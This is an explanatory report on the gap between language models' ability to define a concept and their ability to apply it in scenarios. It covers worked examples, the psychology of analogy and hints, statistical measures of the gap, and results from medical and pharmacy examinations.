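# The factual-to-scenario gap in language models: knowing a concept and applying it to new situations

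## Factual questions and scenario questions about the same concept

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, one piece at a time. Language models often define a concept correctly when asked about it by name, but miss the same concept in a situation that calls for it. The factual-to-scenario gap is the difference in performance between these two tasks. Researchers study it with two kinds of question. A factual question names a concept or fact and asks for its definition or content. A scenario question describes a situation in which the reader must recognise or use the concept, usually without naming it. A factual question and one or more scenario questions about the same concept are called a set of paired items.

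The sunk cost fallacy, a common error in decisions about money and effort, makes a convenient example. A factual question about it could look like this:

> Which of these describes the sunk cost fallacy?
>
> A. Judging an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind
> B. Continuing with something because of past spending that no choice can recover
> C. Preferring a small reward now to a larger one later
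> D. Looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes

The answer is B. A scenario question about the same concept:

> Ines owns a software firm that has spent €400,000 on a booking system for hotels. Finishing it would cost another €60,000. Last month a competitor released a faster and cheaper system, and every hotel Ines has called intends to buy that one. Ines decides to finish hers anyway. "We can't walk away from €400,000," she tells her partner. Is she right?
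>
> A. Yes, because the remaining cost is small next to what the firm has invested
> B. Yes, because a finished product is worth more than an unfinished one
> C. No, because the €60,000 would buy a product that no hotel wants
> D. No, because the firm should have set a larger budget at the start

Here the answer is C, and the words "sunk cost" do not appear. The scenario is based on a question that the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer put to 48 people. In that question, as recounted in Decision Science News' *Would you throw good money after bad?*, the head of an airline company has invested 10 million dollars in a plane that radar cannot detect. The project is 90% complete when another firm starts selling a better plane.

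Someone who answers the question about Ines by way of the concept has to do four things:

1. Notice that the story turns on a known kind of reasoning error, when on its surface it is about software and hotels.
2. Recall the rule, that is, bring the stored knowledge into use: money that no choice can recover should not count in the decision.
3. Match the parts of the rule to the story. The €400,000 is the money already gone, the €60,000 is the cost Ines can still avoid, and the hotels' plans show what she can expect to earn.
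4. Draw the conclusion: €60,000 for almost no income is a bad purchase, so she should stop.

The factual question also requires recall, but it gives the concept's name as a cue. In the Ines scenario, the model has to recall the concept from a story that shares almost no words with the textbook definition.

Psychologists use the word schema for a general pattern with open slots (who, what, under which conditions) that people can fit to new cases. The sunk cost schema has slots for the past spending, the cost still to come and the benefit still to come. These slots need to be filled carefully, because one changed detail can reverse the right choice. Suppose one hotel chain had signed a contract to pay €90,000 on delivery. Finishing would then be the right choice, although Ines's reason for it would still be bad. A model that had learned only to answer "stop" whenever a story mentions large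 past spending would get the original question right and this variant wrong. Researchers use the word application for fitting a recalled rule or schema to the details of a case and drawing the right conclusion.

Small changes in wording alter how much of this work remains. If the story ended with "Which bias does Ines show?", the reader would know there was a bias to find. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) includes the sunk cost fallacy among its 32 concepts. In one of its tasks, models had to judge whether an example was a true instance of a named concept. The model still has to match the example to the concept and reach a conclusion, but it doesn't have to notice that the concept might apply.

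### How a language model picks an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Evaluators usually use these probabilities to grade multiple-choice questions. They give the model a question with four lettered options, end the prompt with a phrase such as "The correct answer is:", and take the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes this method.

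To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to find the right option and then attach the right letter to it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) named the second skill symbol binding and tested it by checking whether a model picks the same option when the order changes. Wiegreffe and colleagues isolated the skill with questions that contain their own answers ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"). Every model they studied could write the colour word without a mistake, but a few could not reliably pick its letter.

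The two operations also seem to happen at different moments. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on two small models. A probe is a simple classifier that tests what information a model's internal activations contain. The probes could detect the position of the winning option as soon as the model had processed the last option, but could detect its letter only shortly before the model answered. When the researchers shuffled the letters and left the option texts in place, the early signal still matched the right position but no longer matched the right letter.

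A model can therefore choose the wrong letter because it has trouble with the format, the question, or both. If both questions in a pair have four lettered options, the format affects both scores, and its effect should roughly cancel when they are compared. If the model defines the concept in its own words but answers the scenario question by letter, some of the apparent gap may come from the difference in format.

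All this assumes that the model answers immediately. With chain-of-thought prompting, it writes out its reasoning first, then predicts the rest of its answer from text that includes that reasoning. This could matter a good deal for the question about Ines, which doesn't name the concept. Once the model has written that the €400,000 is a sunk cost, the rest of its answer can build on that.

There is decent evidence that written reasoning helps models recall facts, but it comes from plain factual questions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy on one set of hard factual questions from 20.6% to 26.2%, apparently because it gave the model more computation before it had to answer. The content of the reasoning also helped. With reasoning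 switched off, a short list of the related facts the model had mentioned while reasoning was enough to recover most of the benefit. Reasoning that contained invented facts ended in a wrong answer more often. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model has stored but cannot give directly, against 5–15% of facts it has not stored.

A model told to answer without reasoning may reason anyway, which can distort comparisons between scores "with reasoning" and "without". Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 models to show no working under any circumstances, but on grade-school mathematics the models still answered at length about a third of the time. In a separate comparison on competition mathematics, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 percentage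 points from chain-of-thought when the baseline was a request for a bare answer. It gained 16.0 points when the researchers forced a bare answer by writing its opening themselves and cutting the model off after a few words. Flagship models from three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. Scenario scores for current models therefore often reflect some reasoning, whatever the instructions were.

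### Inert knowledge and Bloom's levels

Teachers knew of this gap in their students long before anyone tested language models for it. In his essay on the aims of education, carried by The New Republic, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead warned against "inert ideas", ideas "merely received into the mind without being utilized". Stevens traces the thought to a talk Whitehead gave to British mathematicians and mathematics educators in 1916. The Whitehead Research Project's *Whitehead's Philosophy of Education* records that by the time of his 1929 book, he was calling keeping knowledge alive the central problem of education. Inert knowledge differs from parroting, in which a pupil repeats words without understanding them, because a pupil with inert knowledge may understand the idea but never use it. A definition question cannot distinguish between these two problems, either in a pupil or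 in a language model.

Benjamin Bloom and a group of measurement specialists used a similar distinction to sort examination questions. Their 1956 taxonomy had six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Knowledge meant recall, while application meant the "use of abstractions in particular and concrete situations" (the handbook's wording, as reproduced by Vanderbilt University). The group assumed that each level required mastery of the simpler ones. Krathwohl (2002), in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, describes the later version, whose levels are remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. He adds that analyses of curricula and tests have almost always found a heavy emphasis on recognition and recall.

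In the revised taxonomy, the definition question about sunk costs belongs under "remember." The story about Ines could fall under either of two higher levels. Classifying her situation as an instance of the concept belongs under "understand," while working out what she should do is closer to "apply," which means carrying out or using a procedure in a given situation. The levels can overlap, but the taxonomy still orders them by complexity, so we would expect students, too, to do somewhat worse on scenarios than on definitions. A gap in that direction is therefore not enough to show anything peculiar to language models.

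### The radiation problem and the use of a hint

Bloom's levels classify questions but don't explain why a particular person fails one. The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak found a way to investigate this. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), they gave students a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. Few people think of the best solution, which is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

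Some of the students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Small groups can pass safely along the roads to it, but a large force would set off the mines on every road. He therefore splits up his army and sends the groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays. In two of the experiments, students studied the story as a memory exercise and then worked on the medical problem as a separate task. One group in these experiments was given the problem both before and after the story. Students who received a hint were told that an earlier story might help, but not how.

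| What the students had | Found the solution | Number of students |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 8% | 50 |
| The story among two unrelated ones, no hint | 20% | 15 |
| The story among two unrelated ones, with the hint | 92% | 12 |
| The story alone, before the hint | 43% | 37 |
| The story alone, after the hint (same students) | 76% | 37 |

The students who failed without a hint still remembered the story. Gick and Holyoak divided it into 43 statements, and the group without the hint recalled 33.5 of them on average, compared with 32.1 in the group with the hint. Most of the students without the hint never thought of using the story. Of the three who found a solution, two gave only a partial one and said that the stories had not occurred to them.

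The hint removes the need to notice that the story is relevant, but students must still match it to the problem. Students who succeed only after the hint were therefore able to apply the story all along, while those who still fail have trouble with application. When the story came with two others, 80% of students failed without the hint and 8% failed with it, which suggests that nearly all the difficulty lay in noticing. When the story came alone, 57% failed at first and 24% still failed after the hint, which suggests that a good part of the difficulty lay in application. The groups were small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

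In a further experiment, students differed in how well they applied a story even though everyone given one could reread it and knew it might help. Of those given the fortress story, 76% found at least part of the solution to the tumour problem. Only 49% did so when given a story in which the general splits his army for a parade, which uses the same solution for a different kind of problem. Failure to notice that the story was relevant can hardly explain this drop, which arose because the parts of the parade story match the tumour problem less closely.

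The main result has held up. Pedone et al. (2001) report that typically about 10% of participants solve the problem with no story, about 30% solve it with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% solve it after the hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and again found that people who received the hint did significantly better. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe the design as a common way to study retrieval (recall).

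This method is imperfect. Gick and Holyoak suspected that a hint may lead people to think of the story more abstractly, which would also make the matching easier. They also pointed out that students with only three stories in memory could try each in turn, which would be hopeless in ordinary life.

The design is easy to apply to language models. The evaluator asks the question about Ines twice, the second time with a sentence that names the sunk cost fallacy or tells the model to consider it. If accuracy rises, the model had usable knowledge that it did not apply when given the story alone. If accuracy does not change, the model may be misapplying the rule, or it may know the definition without understanding the concept, and this test cannot distinguish the two. The hint may also give away the answer. The version with the €90,000 contract helps check for this, because a model that answers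 "stop" whenever it reads the words "sunk cost" will get that version wrong.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested three models on terms that a particular source defines in its own way. They went further than a hint and put the definition itself in the prompt. This removed most of the errors on questions with a synthetic vocabulary, but only about half of them on questions from real commercial contracts. The remaining errors can hardly be failures of recall, since the prompt contained the definition.

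### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four explanations of the gap, and more than one may be true. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a model can define a concept it does not have, which they call potemkin understanding. Another possibility is that the model has the concept but the scenario does not prompt the model to use it. SAGE-Eval, a test used in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), checks for this with prompts that only indirectly involve a safety fact the model should raise. The model may also recall the rule but misapply it, much as *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that explain algorithms perfectly but cannot reliably carry them out. The simplest explanation is that scenario questions are harder for anyone because they involve more reading, more steps and more tempting wrong options.

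## How the gap is measured

Scenario questions may be harder for anyone, so what researchers can conclude from a gap depends on which questions they compare. They can sort an existing exam's questions into recall and scenario questions, or write paired recall and scenario questions about the same concepts.

### Sorted questions and paired questions

Sorting takes little work because the questions already exist. Experts label each one, often by Bloom's levels, and compare the model's accuracy in the two groups. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* did this with 1,041 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 87.2% of the lower-order questions correctly and 84.7% of the higher-order ones. But the two groups cover different concepts, so a model could do worse on the scenarios only because they are about rarer diseases.

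*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort 7,340 Korean exam questions by how hard it is to connect the required knowledge to the case. The accuracy of three Korean models fell from 88.5% on questions that spell out the connection to 60.0% on questions where several rules compete and the model must decide which one applies. But the harder questions also required specialised professional knowledge more often (77.3%, against 40.3% of the easier ones), and nearly three quarters of them came from one collection of licensing exams. These figures therefore don't show how much of the 28.5-point drop comes from difficulty applying knowledge.

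Sorting the questions also relies on labels that experts disagree about. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues' two annotators reached 0.60, and the raters in *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam* reached 0.67. Wrong labels mix the two groups, which shrinks the measured difference. If 15% of the questions in each group belong in the other, the measured difference is 70% of the true one.

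Comparisons between studies are even less precise. Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026) pooled 41 studies in *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*. Model version explained more than half of the variation in accuracy, while whether a question included a case description explained at most 3%. Case descriptions may still matter, because differences in the questions and their difficulty across studies could easily hide a moderate effect.

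Paired items avoid much of this by keeping the concept the same, which takes care. For each source question, Kim and colleagues listed the rules and facts needed to answer it, then had a model write a new question that required the same knowledge but more application. When they left out the list, the share of new questions that needed outside knowledge rose from 1.9% to 20.4%.

Their 287 final questions are better for studying errors than for estimating how common errors are. At least two of the three Korean models had missed each source question, and the researchers kept a new question only if a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, got it wrong. Almost any model will score lower on a set built this way than on ordinary scenarios.

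### A worked example with 100 concepts

Suppose a model answers one factual question and one scenario question about each of 100 concepts, with these results:

| | Scenario right | Scenario wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual right | 70 | 22 | 92 |
| Factual wrong | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Researchers can summarise this table in several ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
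|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 92% − 74% | 18 points |
| Conditional failure rate | 22/92 | 24% |
| Chance-corrected gap, four options in both questions | 0.89 − 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Chance-corrected gap, scenario question yes/no | 0.89 − 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Gap in log-odds | ln(92/8) − ln(74/26) | 1.4 |
| McNemar's statistic | (22 − 4)²/(22 + 4) | 12.5 |

The raw gap is accuracy on factual questions minus accuracy on scenario questions. Counted in concepts, it is the 22 where only the factual answer was right minus the 4 where only the scenario answer was right, so failures in opposite directions cancel out.

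The conditional failure rate is how often a model misses the scenario question for a concept when it answered the factual question correctly. It excludes concepts the model could not define, but it can be high even when there is no raw gap. For example, a model that got both questions right on 60 concepts, only the factual one on 20 and only the scenario one on another 20 would score 80% on each type of question. Its raw gap would be zero, but its conditional failure rate would be 25% (20 of 80). The conditional failure rate should therefore be reported with the raw gap.

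This rate is also hard to compare between models, because each model defines a different set of concepts correctly. *We Are What We Remember* (2026), which tests memory systems for chatbots that play a character, reports a "knowing–using gap" of 20.1 points for its own system. To make the comparison fair, the paper also compares the systems on only the 36 test situations for which all four knew the relevant facts, though this leaves few cases.

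#### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing will still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, and half of yes/no questions. As *FactoryBench* (2026) points out, a score of 50% demonstrates nothing when chance is one half, but beats guessing when chance is one quarter. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy a will be s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives the usual correction:

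s = (a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

The result is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for the score expected from guessing. *MuseBench* (2026) applies the formula because its questions have different numbers of options. *STEER-ME* (2025) uses an equivalent method that gives one point for each right answer and subtracts 1/(k − 1) for each wrong one. Spain's entrance exams for specialist medical training work the same way. According to García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, candidates gain three points for a right answer to a four-option question and lose one for a wrong answer.

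In the example, the factual score of 92% becomes (0.92 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.89. With four options, the scenario score of 74% becomes (0.74 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.65, and the gap is 0.24. If the scenario question were yes/no, the same 74% would become (0.74 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.48, and the gap would be 0.41. The same score is much weaker evidence of knowledge when guessing would get half the questions right. Mancoridis and colleagues account for guessing in their potemkin rate by doubling the error rate on yes/no tasks.

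The correction assumes that a model that can't identify the answer is equally likely to pick any option. If it can rule out two of the four, it is guessing between the other two, and the corrected score will overstate its knowledge.

#### Points and log-odds

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. They are 92/8, or 11.5, for the factual questions and 74/26, or about 2.8, for the scenarios. The log-odds gap is the difference between the natural logarithms of these two numbers, about 1.4. A gap of 1.4 means the odds are about four times as high on the factual questions.

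Log-odds are useful when models start from different levels. A drop from 60% to 42% is also 18 points, but its log-odds gap is only 0.73. It raises the number of errors by less than half, whereas a drop from 92% to 74% more than triples it. Near 100%, however, log-odds become very sensitive to single answers. Going from 99 to 98 right answers out of 100 lowers the log-odds by 0.70, nearly as much as going from 60 to 42. At 100% the log-odds are infinite.

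#### Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

McNemar's test uses only the 26 concepts on which exactly one of the two answers was right. If the questions were equally hard for the model, either answer would be equally likely to be the right one. The statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), where b is the number of concepts on which only the first answer was right and c is the number on which only the second was. It would exceed 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time. The split was 22 to 4, which gives a value of 12.5. The probability of a value at least that large arising by chance is about 0.0004, so chance is a poor explanation for the split.

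The test comes in several versions, which can lead to different conclusions when the split is less clear. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with a split of 16 to 6. The plain version gives a p-value of 0.033 and the traditional exact version gives 0.053, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. They recommend the plain version or a modified exact version called mid-p. They advise against the traditional exact version and a common "continuity correction" because these miss too many real differences.

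Wu and Xiao's experiment with locally defined terms shows why it helps to count spoiled answers as well as fixed ones. For one model, adding the source's definition to 761 questions fixed 209 wrong answers and spoiled 6 right ones, which gives a McNemar statistic of about 192. An explanation the model wrote itself, without seeing the source, fixed 86 answers and spoiled 79. The statistic is then 0.3, which is no sign of a real improvement, although the 86 fixes alone would have suggested a large one.

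A clear result from McNemar's test still leaves the size of the gap uncertain. In the example, with 100 concepts, the 95% confidence interval for the raw gap runs from about 9 to 27 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing standard errors with scores and computing differences question by question. Results for scenarios about the same concept tend to rise and fall together, so 500 scenarios about 100 concepts provide less information than 500 about separate concepts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends these methods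 to comparisons among many models and adds a correction for the number of comparisons.

#### Looking for knowledge inside the model

All these measures use a correct answer to the factual question as the sign of knowledge. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, instead trained a probe to find the correct answer in a model's activations and compared the probe's choice with the model's own. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a small Qwen model got 58.8% right and the probe did 21.3 points better. On science and mathematics questions from a standard knowledge test, the probe did only 0.2 points better.

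This method needs no factual question, and it can find information the model fails to use. But researchers train the probe on correct answers, so it may learn patterns in a particular test that have little to do with what the model knows. The method also measures something different from the factual-to-scenario gap, since it compares the probe and the model on the same question.

### Other causes of a gap

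The simplest problem in measuring the gap is that the factual and scenario questions may differ in difficulty. Question writers can make the gap nearly any size by changing how hard the questions are. If the wrong answers in the question about Ines were silly, almost every model would get it right. If the question also involved a tax deduction, a penalty clause and a second investor, many people who understand sunk costs would get it wrong. Pairing questions by concept doesn't prevent this, but researchers can at least record the features that make questions hard. For example, *Factors Associated With the Accuracy of Large Language Models* reports the length of 282 medical questions, how many use negative wording or case scenarios, and indices of their difficulty.

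Scenario questions are usually longer than factual ones, and length alone can cause errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-70B lists of numbers and asked whether all of them were positive. The concept is simple, but accuracy fell sharply as the lists grew, even when the prompt included a procedure for checking the numbers one by one. One way to control for length is to put a story of equal length before the factual question. If accuracy on that question drops too, some of the gap is due to length.

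High scores also make the gap hard to measure. García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested 12 configurations of recent models on the Spanish exams, and all 12 answered the same 668 of the 828 questions correctly. Only the other 160 questions could reveal any difference between them. If a model scores close to 100% on both factual and scenario questions, its measured gap has to be small, although harder scenarios might reveal a wide one. If only its factual score is that high, concepts it barely knows count as "defined correctly" along with those it knows thoroughly.

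Weak distractors, wrong options that are easy to rule out, let a model answer a multiple-choice question without knowing the concept. On the Spanish exams, always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Weak distractors in scenario questions make the gap look smaller because they hide failures, while those in factual questions make it look larger because a model seems to know definitions it could not have produced.

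In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models choose a wrong word that plausibly fits a definition. They gave models a definition and four words, then replaced the correct word with another that fitted the definition fairly well. The models chose this wrong word 28 to 41% of the time. They chose the correct word far more often when it was available, so most of their success depended on the right answer. Asking a model to define the concept in its own words avoids the problem, but the two questions then differ in format again.

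Contamination can also widen or narrow the gap. Textbook definitions appear in so many places that a factual question often closely matches something in the training data, while a newly written scenario does not, which widens the gap. A published exam may narrow it if the model has seen the scenarios along with their answers. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues, 2026) used 107 questions that neurologists wrote themselves to avoid contamination. Using a recent exam is a weaker safeguard. García-Hidalgo and colleagues used exam papers from January 2026 and still warned that the date alone could not rule out exposure to the same or similar questions.

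Finally, the grading may be wrong. If 10% of the scenario questions have a wrong answer key, a model that understands everything will score 90% on them, which will look like a 10-point gap. Wu and Xiao had a model draft their answer keys, then asked two other models to check 20 from each source. Both checkers supported 18 of the 20 keys for synthetic questions but only 3 of the 20 for questions based on Reddit glossaries, so Wu and Xiao treated the Reddit results as exploratory. Xia and colleagues compared their model judge with three human annotators. It agreed with the majority on 92–96% of decisions about matters such as synonyms, but on only 66% of decisions about whether a definition picked out a single word. A grader's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the judgement that matters.

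### Subtracting the human gap

Many of these problems affect people too. A long story slows human readers, and a wrong answer key costs a knowledgeable person a point just as it costs a model one. Researchers can remove some of these effects by giving people the same questions and subtracting their gap from the model's:

excess gap = (model factual − model scenario) − (human factual − human scenario)

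If students scored 85% on the factual questions and 73% on the scenario questions in the worked example, their gap would be 12 points. Two thirds of the model's 18-point gap would reflect difficulties that people share, leaving an excess gap of 6 points.

Almomani and colleagues' neurology test allows this calculation with real scores, although it uses sorted questions about different concepts:

| | Lower-order | Higher-order | Gap | Excess over residents |
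|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology residents | 66.4% | 63.5% | 2.9 points | – |
| Early Claude model | 66.0% | 47.4% | 18.6 points | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-5 | 82.0% | 86.0% | −4.0 points | −6.9 points |

The early model had much more trouble with higher-order questions than the residents did, while ChatGPT-5 had none. With only 50 and 57 questions in the two groups, the margin of error on the early model's gap is about 18 points, so it is very uncertain how much larger that gap is than the residents'.

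Medical students also show a small gap. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* reports average scores of 73.0% on recall questions and 70.4% on questions that required understanding or application. The following year's students, who could consult their books, scored higher on both kinds of question (88.7% and 84.4%), but the gap remained. The two years used different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

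Subtracting the human gap from the model's can mislead when people and models start from different levels. Suppose the students in the worked example had scored 60% and 42%. Their gap would be 18 points, the same as the model's, so the excess would be zero. In log-odds, though, the model's gap is 1.40 and theirs would be 0.73, so the excess would be 0.67. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate the problem in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, but they save different amounts of time, and neither speed nor time is the wrong scale to use.

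A change of scale can create or remove a difference between two gaps unless one group does better on scenarios than on factual questions and the other does worse. This was the case for ChatGPT-5 and the residents, so no change of scale could make their gaps equal. Another solution is to compare a model with people who have about the same factual score. The early Claude model and the residents had factual scores within half a point of each other, and on any sensible scale the model's score fell further on scenarios.

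Even a well-matched average can hide differences between individual questions. García-Hidalgo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.40 between the difficulty of the Spanish exam questions for people and for models. When they simulated results in which the same questions were hard for models and people, but models did better on all of them, the correlation was 0.63. Some questions must therefore be hard for models for reasons that do not apply to people, or the reverse. Human results for every pair of questions are better than one human average for the whole test.

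The people should also answer both questions, so that researchers can compute a human conditional failure rate, which here is how often people who can define the sunk cost fallacy still misjudge Ines's decision. This rate is the natural comparison for the model's. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they believe people who understood the concepts would not make, but they did not measure how often people make them.

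### What each explanation predicts

A human comparison can show that a gap is unusual, but finding its cause requires changing the questions or the model. The four explanations lead us to expect different results:

| Change | The model lacks the concept | The scenario does not bring the knowledge to mind | The model misapplies the rule | Scenario questions are harder for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
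| Name the concept | Little improvement | Gap mostly closes | Little improvement | People and models improve by similar amounts |
| Supply the definition | Little improvement, since the model can already recite it | Gap mostly closes | Errors remain, especially in long or complicated cases | People still make similar errors |
| Allow written reasoning | Reasoning may state the definition and then contradict it | Gap shrinks when the reasoning mentions the concept | Gap shrinks when the model works through each condition | Gains are largest on questions with many steps, whatever their kind |
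| Invent a concept and define it in the prompt | Model repeats the definition but cannot use it | Little or no gap, since the rule is in view | Gap resembles that for familiar rules of equal complexity | Gap resembles that of people given the same concept |
| Use a larger model | Definitions may improve before use does | Gap shrinks if larger models notice more cues | Gap shrinks if larger models carry out steps more reliably | Both scores rise, and the gap shrinks near the ceiling |
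| Change the training data | Varied examples help more than further definitions | Cases that leave the concept unnamed help most | Practice with rules helps even on new concepts | Gap still follows difficulty once both kinds of question are equally familiar |

Naming the concept is the most useful of these tests, but it needs a control, because a model may succeed on a second attempt by luck. Xia and colleagues tried definitions for which six models had failed to produce the right word in 21 attempts. Another 20 attempts without help recovered 11.2% of the English words they analysed. Giving the correct first letter raised success by a further 50 points, while a wrong letter lowered it below the rate for unaided retries. An experimenter could do the same with the Ines question by asking it again unchanged, then mentioning sunk costs, and then mentioning an irrelevant bias. If the irrelevant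 bias helps as much as the relevant one, the model has probably just learned from the hint that the question contains a trap.

When a test supplies a definition, the meaning of the result depends on who wrote the definition. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) had models explain a grammatical rule, then gave them back their explanation before asking whether a sentence was grammatical. Accuracy went up, which suggests that the models had relevant knowledge they were not using. The benefit was smaller when a model misread the structure of the sentence, as the misapplication view would predict. In Wu and Xiao's experiment, by contrast, a model's own explanations hardly helped, because it had never learned the local meanings. A definition from outside can therefore supply knowledge the model lacks as well as prompt it to use knowledge it has, and only a comparison with the model's own definition can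 separate these effects.

Invented concepts should also have invented names. When Wu and Xiao withheld the definitions, one model missed 44.2% of questions about common words with a new meaning, but only 25.3% of questions about made-up words. Errors caused by a familiar word's old meaning could look like a failure to apply the new rule.

If a model still makes errors after a hint, their pattern can help show whether it lacks the concept or misapplies the rule. A model that has the rule but misapplies it should do well on short cases, and its written reasoning should contain a specific wrong step. A model that lacks the concept should also fail on simple cases and contradict its own definition.

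Failures are easier to locate when a system stores its memories outside the model. *We Are What We Remember* examined 100 failed replies from its own chatbot system. In 36 of them, the relevant memory never reached the model that wrote the reply. In the other 64, the model received the memory but failed to use it.

For an ordinary language model, researchers can attempt a similar division by adding help in stages. In the worked example, the model defined 22 concepts correctly but missed them in the scenario. Suppose that asking again fixes 3 of these failures, naming the concept fixes those 3 and 9 more, and supplying a full definition fixes another 2. Roughly 9 of the failures then look like failures of recall, and 2 suggest an incomplete grasp of the definition. Researchers could give the remaining 8 questions to people who know the concepts. If those people also miss most of them, flawed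 questions are the most likely explanation.

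## What professional examinations show

Most published comparisons between recall and application in language models come from medicine. Medical examinations contain both kinds of question and often come with scores from human candidates. They also span many countries, specialties and years, so researchers can check whether a gap is general or appears mainly with particular models and question sets. Nearly all these studies sort existing questions into categories rather than pairing factual and scenario questions about the same concept. The categories match factual and scenario questions only roughly, because "higher-order" questions usually describe a patient but some ask for a calculation or a classification.

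### Early chatbots

*Performance of ChatGPT on questions from the Brazilian College of Radiology* (Leitão, Salvador and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, in May and June 2023 on 165 questions from the annual test for radiology residents in Brazil. ChatGPT correctly answered 64.4% of the 59 lower-order questions and 47.2% of the 106 higher-order ones. The researchers concluded that it could recognise and state concepts but still needed to improve on more complex problems.

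Other results from the same test fit this conclusion less well. When the researchers grouped the questions by style, ChatGPT did best on those that required applying a concept (66.7%) and worst on anatomy (2 out of 10). It also answered 90% of the physics questions correctly, compared with 48% of the clinical ones, so the subject of a question mattered more than its level. The researchers attributed its 77 errors to missing knowledge and found none caused by misreading a question.

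Almomani and colleagues gave their 107 neurology questions to eight models, including the early Claude model and ChatGPT-5. The four weakest models overall all did worse on higher-order questions than on lower-order ones, by 3 points (Google's Bard), 5 points (the first Gemini), 13 points (ChatGPT-3.5) and 19 points (the early Claude). The four strongest did about equally well on both kinds or better on the higher-order ones. From the first Gemini to Gemini 2.5, scores rose from 42% to 72% on lower-order questions and from 37% to 82.5% on higher-order ones.

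Most of these gaps are too small to distinguish from zero in a test of this size, but the pattern across the eight models is hard to dismiss. The questions stayed the same, so how hard they are for people cannot explain why the gap disappeared.

### Pharmacy and prenatal diagnosis

Some later tests still found a gap. In *Evaluating the Accuracy and Educational Potential of Generative AI Models*, Tran, Le and Phan (2025) wrote 120 pharmacy questions, 30 at each of four Bloom levels, and gave them to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 2.5. The models' combined accuracy fell from 86.7% at the "remember" level to 83.3% at "understand", 74.4% at "apply" and 65.6% at "analyse".

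Most of this decline came from arithmetic. The questions covered three subjects, with 30 answers per subject at each level:

| Subject | Correct at "remember" | Correct at "analyse" | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 27 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 14 |
| Therapeutics | 27 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 5 |
| Biostatistics | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 0 |

Calculations account for 14 of the 19 lost answers. These questions had no options to choose from, so the models had to work out a number, and one slip in a long calculation is enough to make the answer wrong. A model could therefore recognise the right method, set it up properly and still lose the point.

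Therapeutics, the choice of treatments, is closer to the scenarios this report covers. ChatGPT 3.5 made 16 of the 20 errors in that subject. ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 2.5 made the other 4 in 80 combined answers, which leaves almost no room for a gap between recall and analysis. Across the whole test, these two models got 55 of 60 answers right at the "remember" level and 44 of 60 at "analyse", but therapeutics can explain at most 4 of the 11 answers separating those scores.

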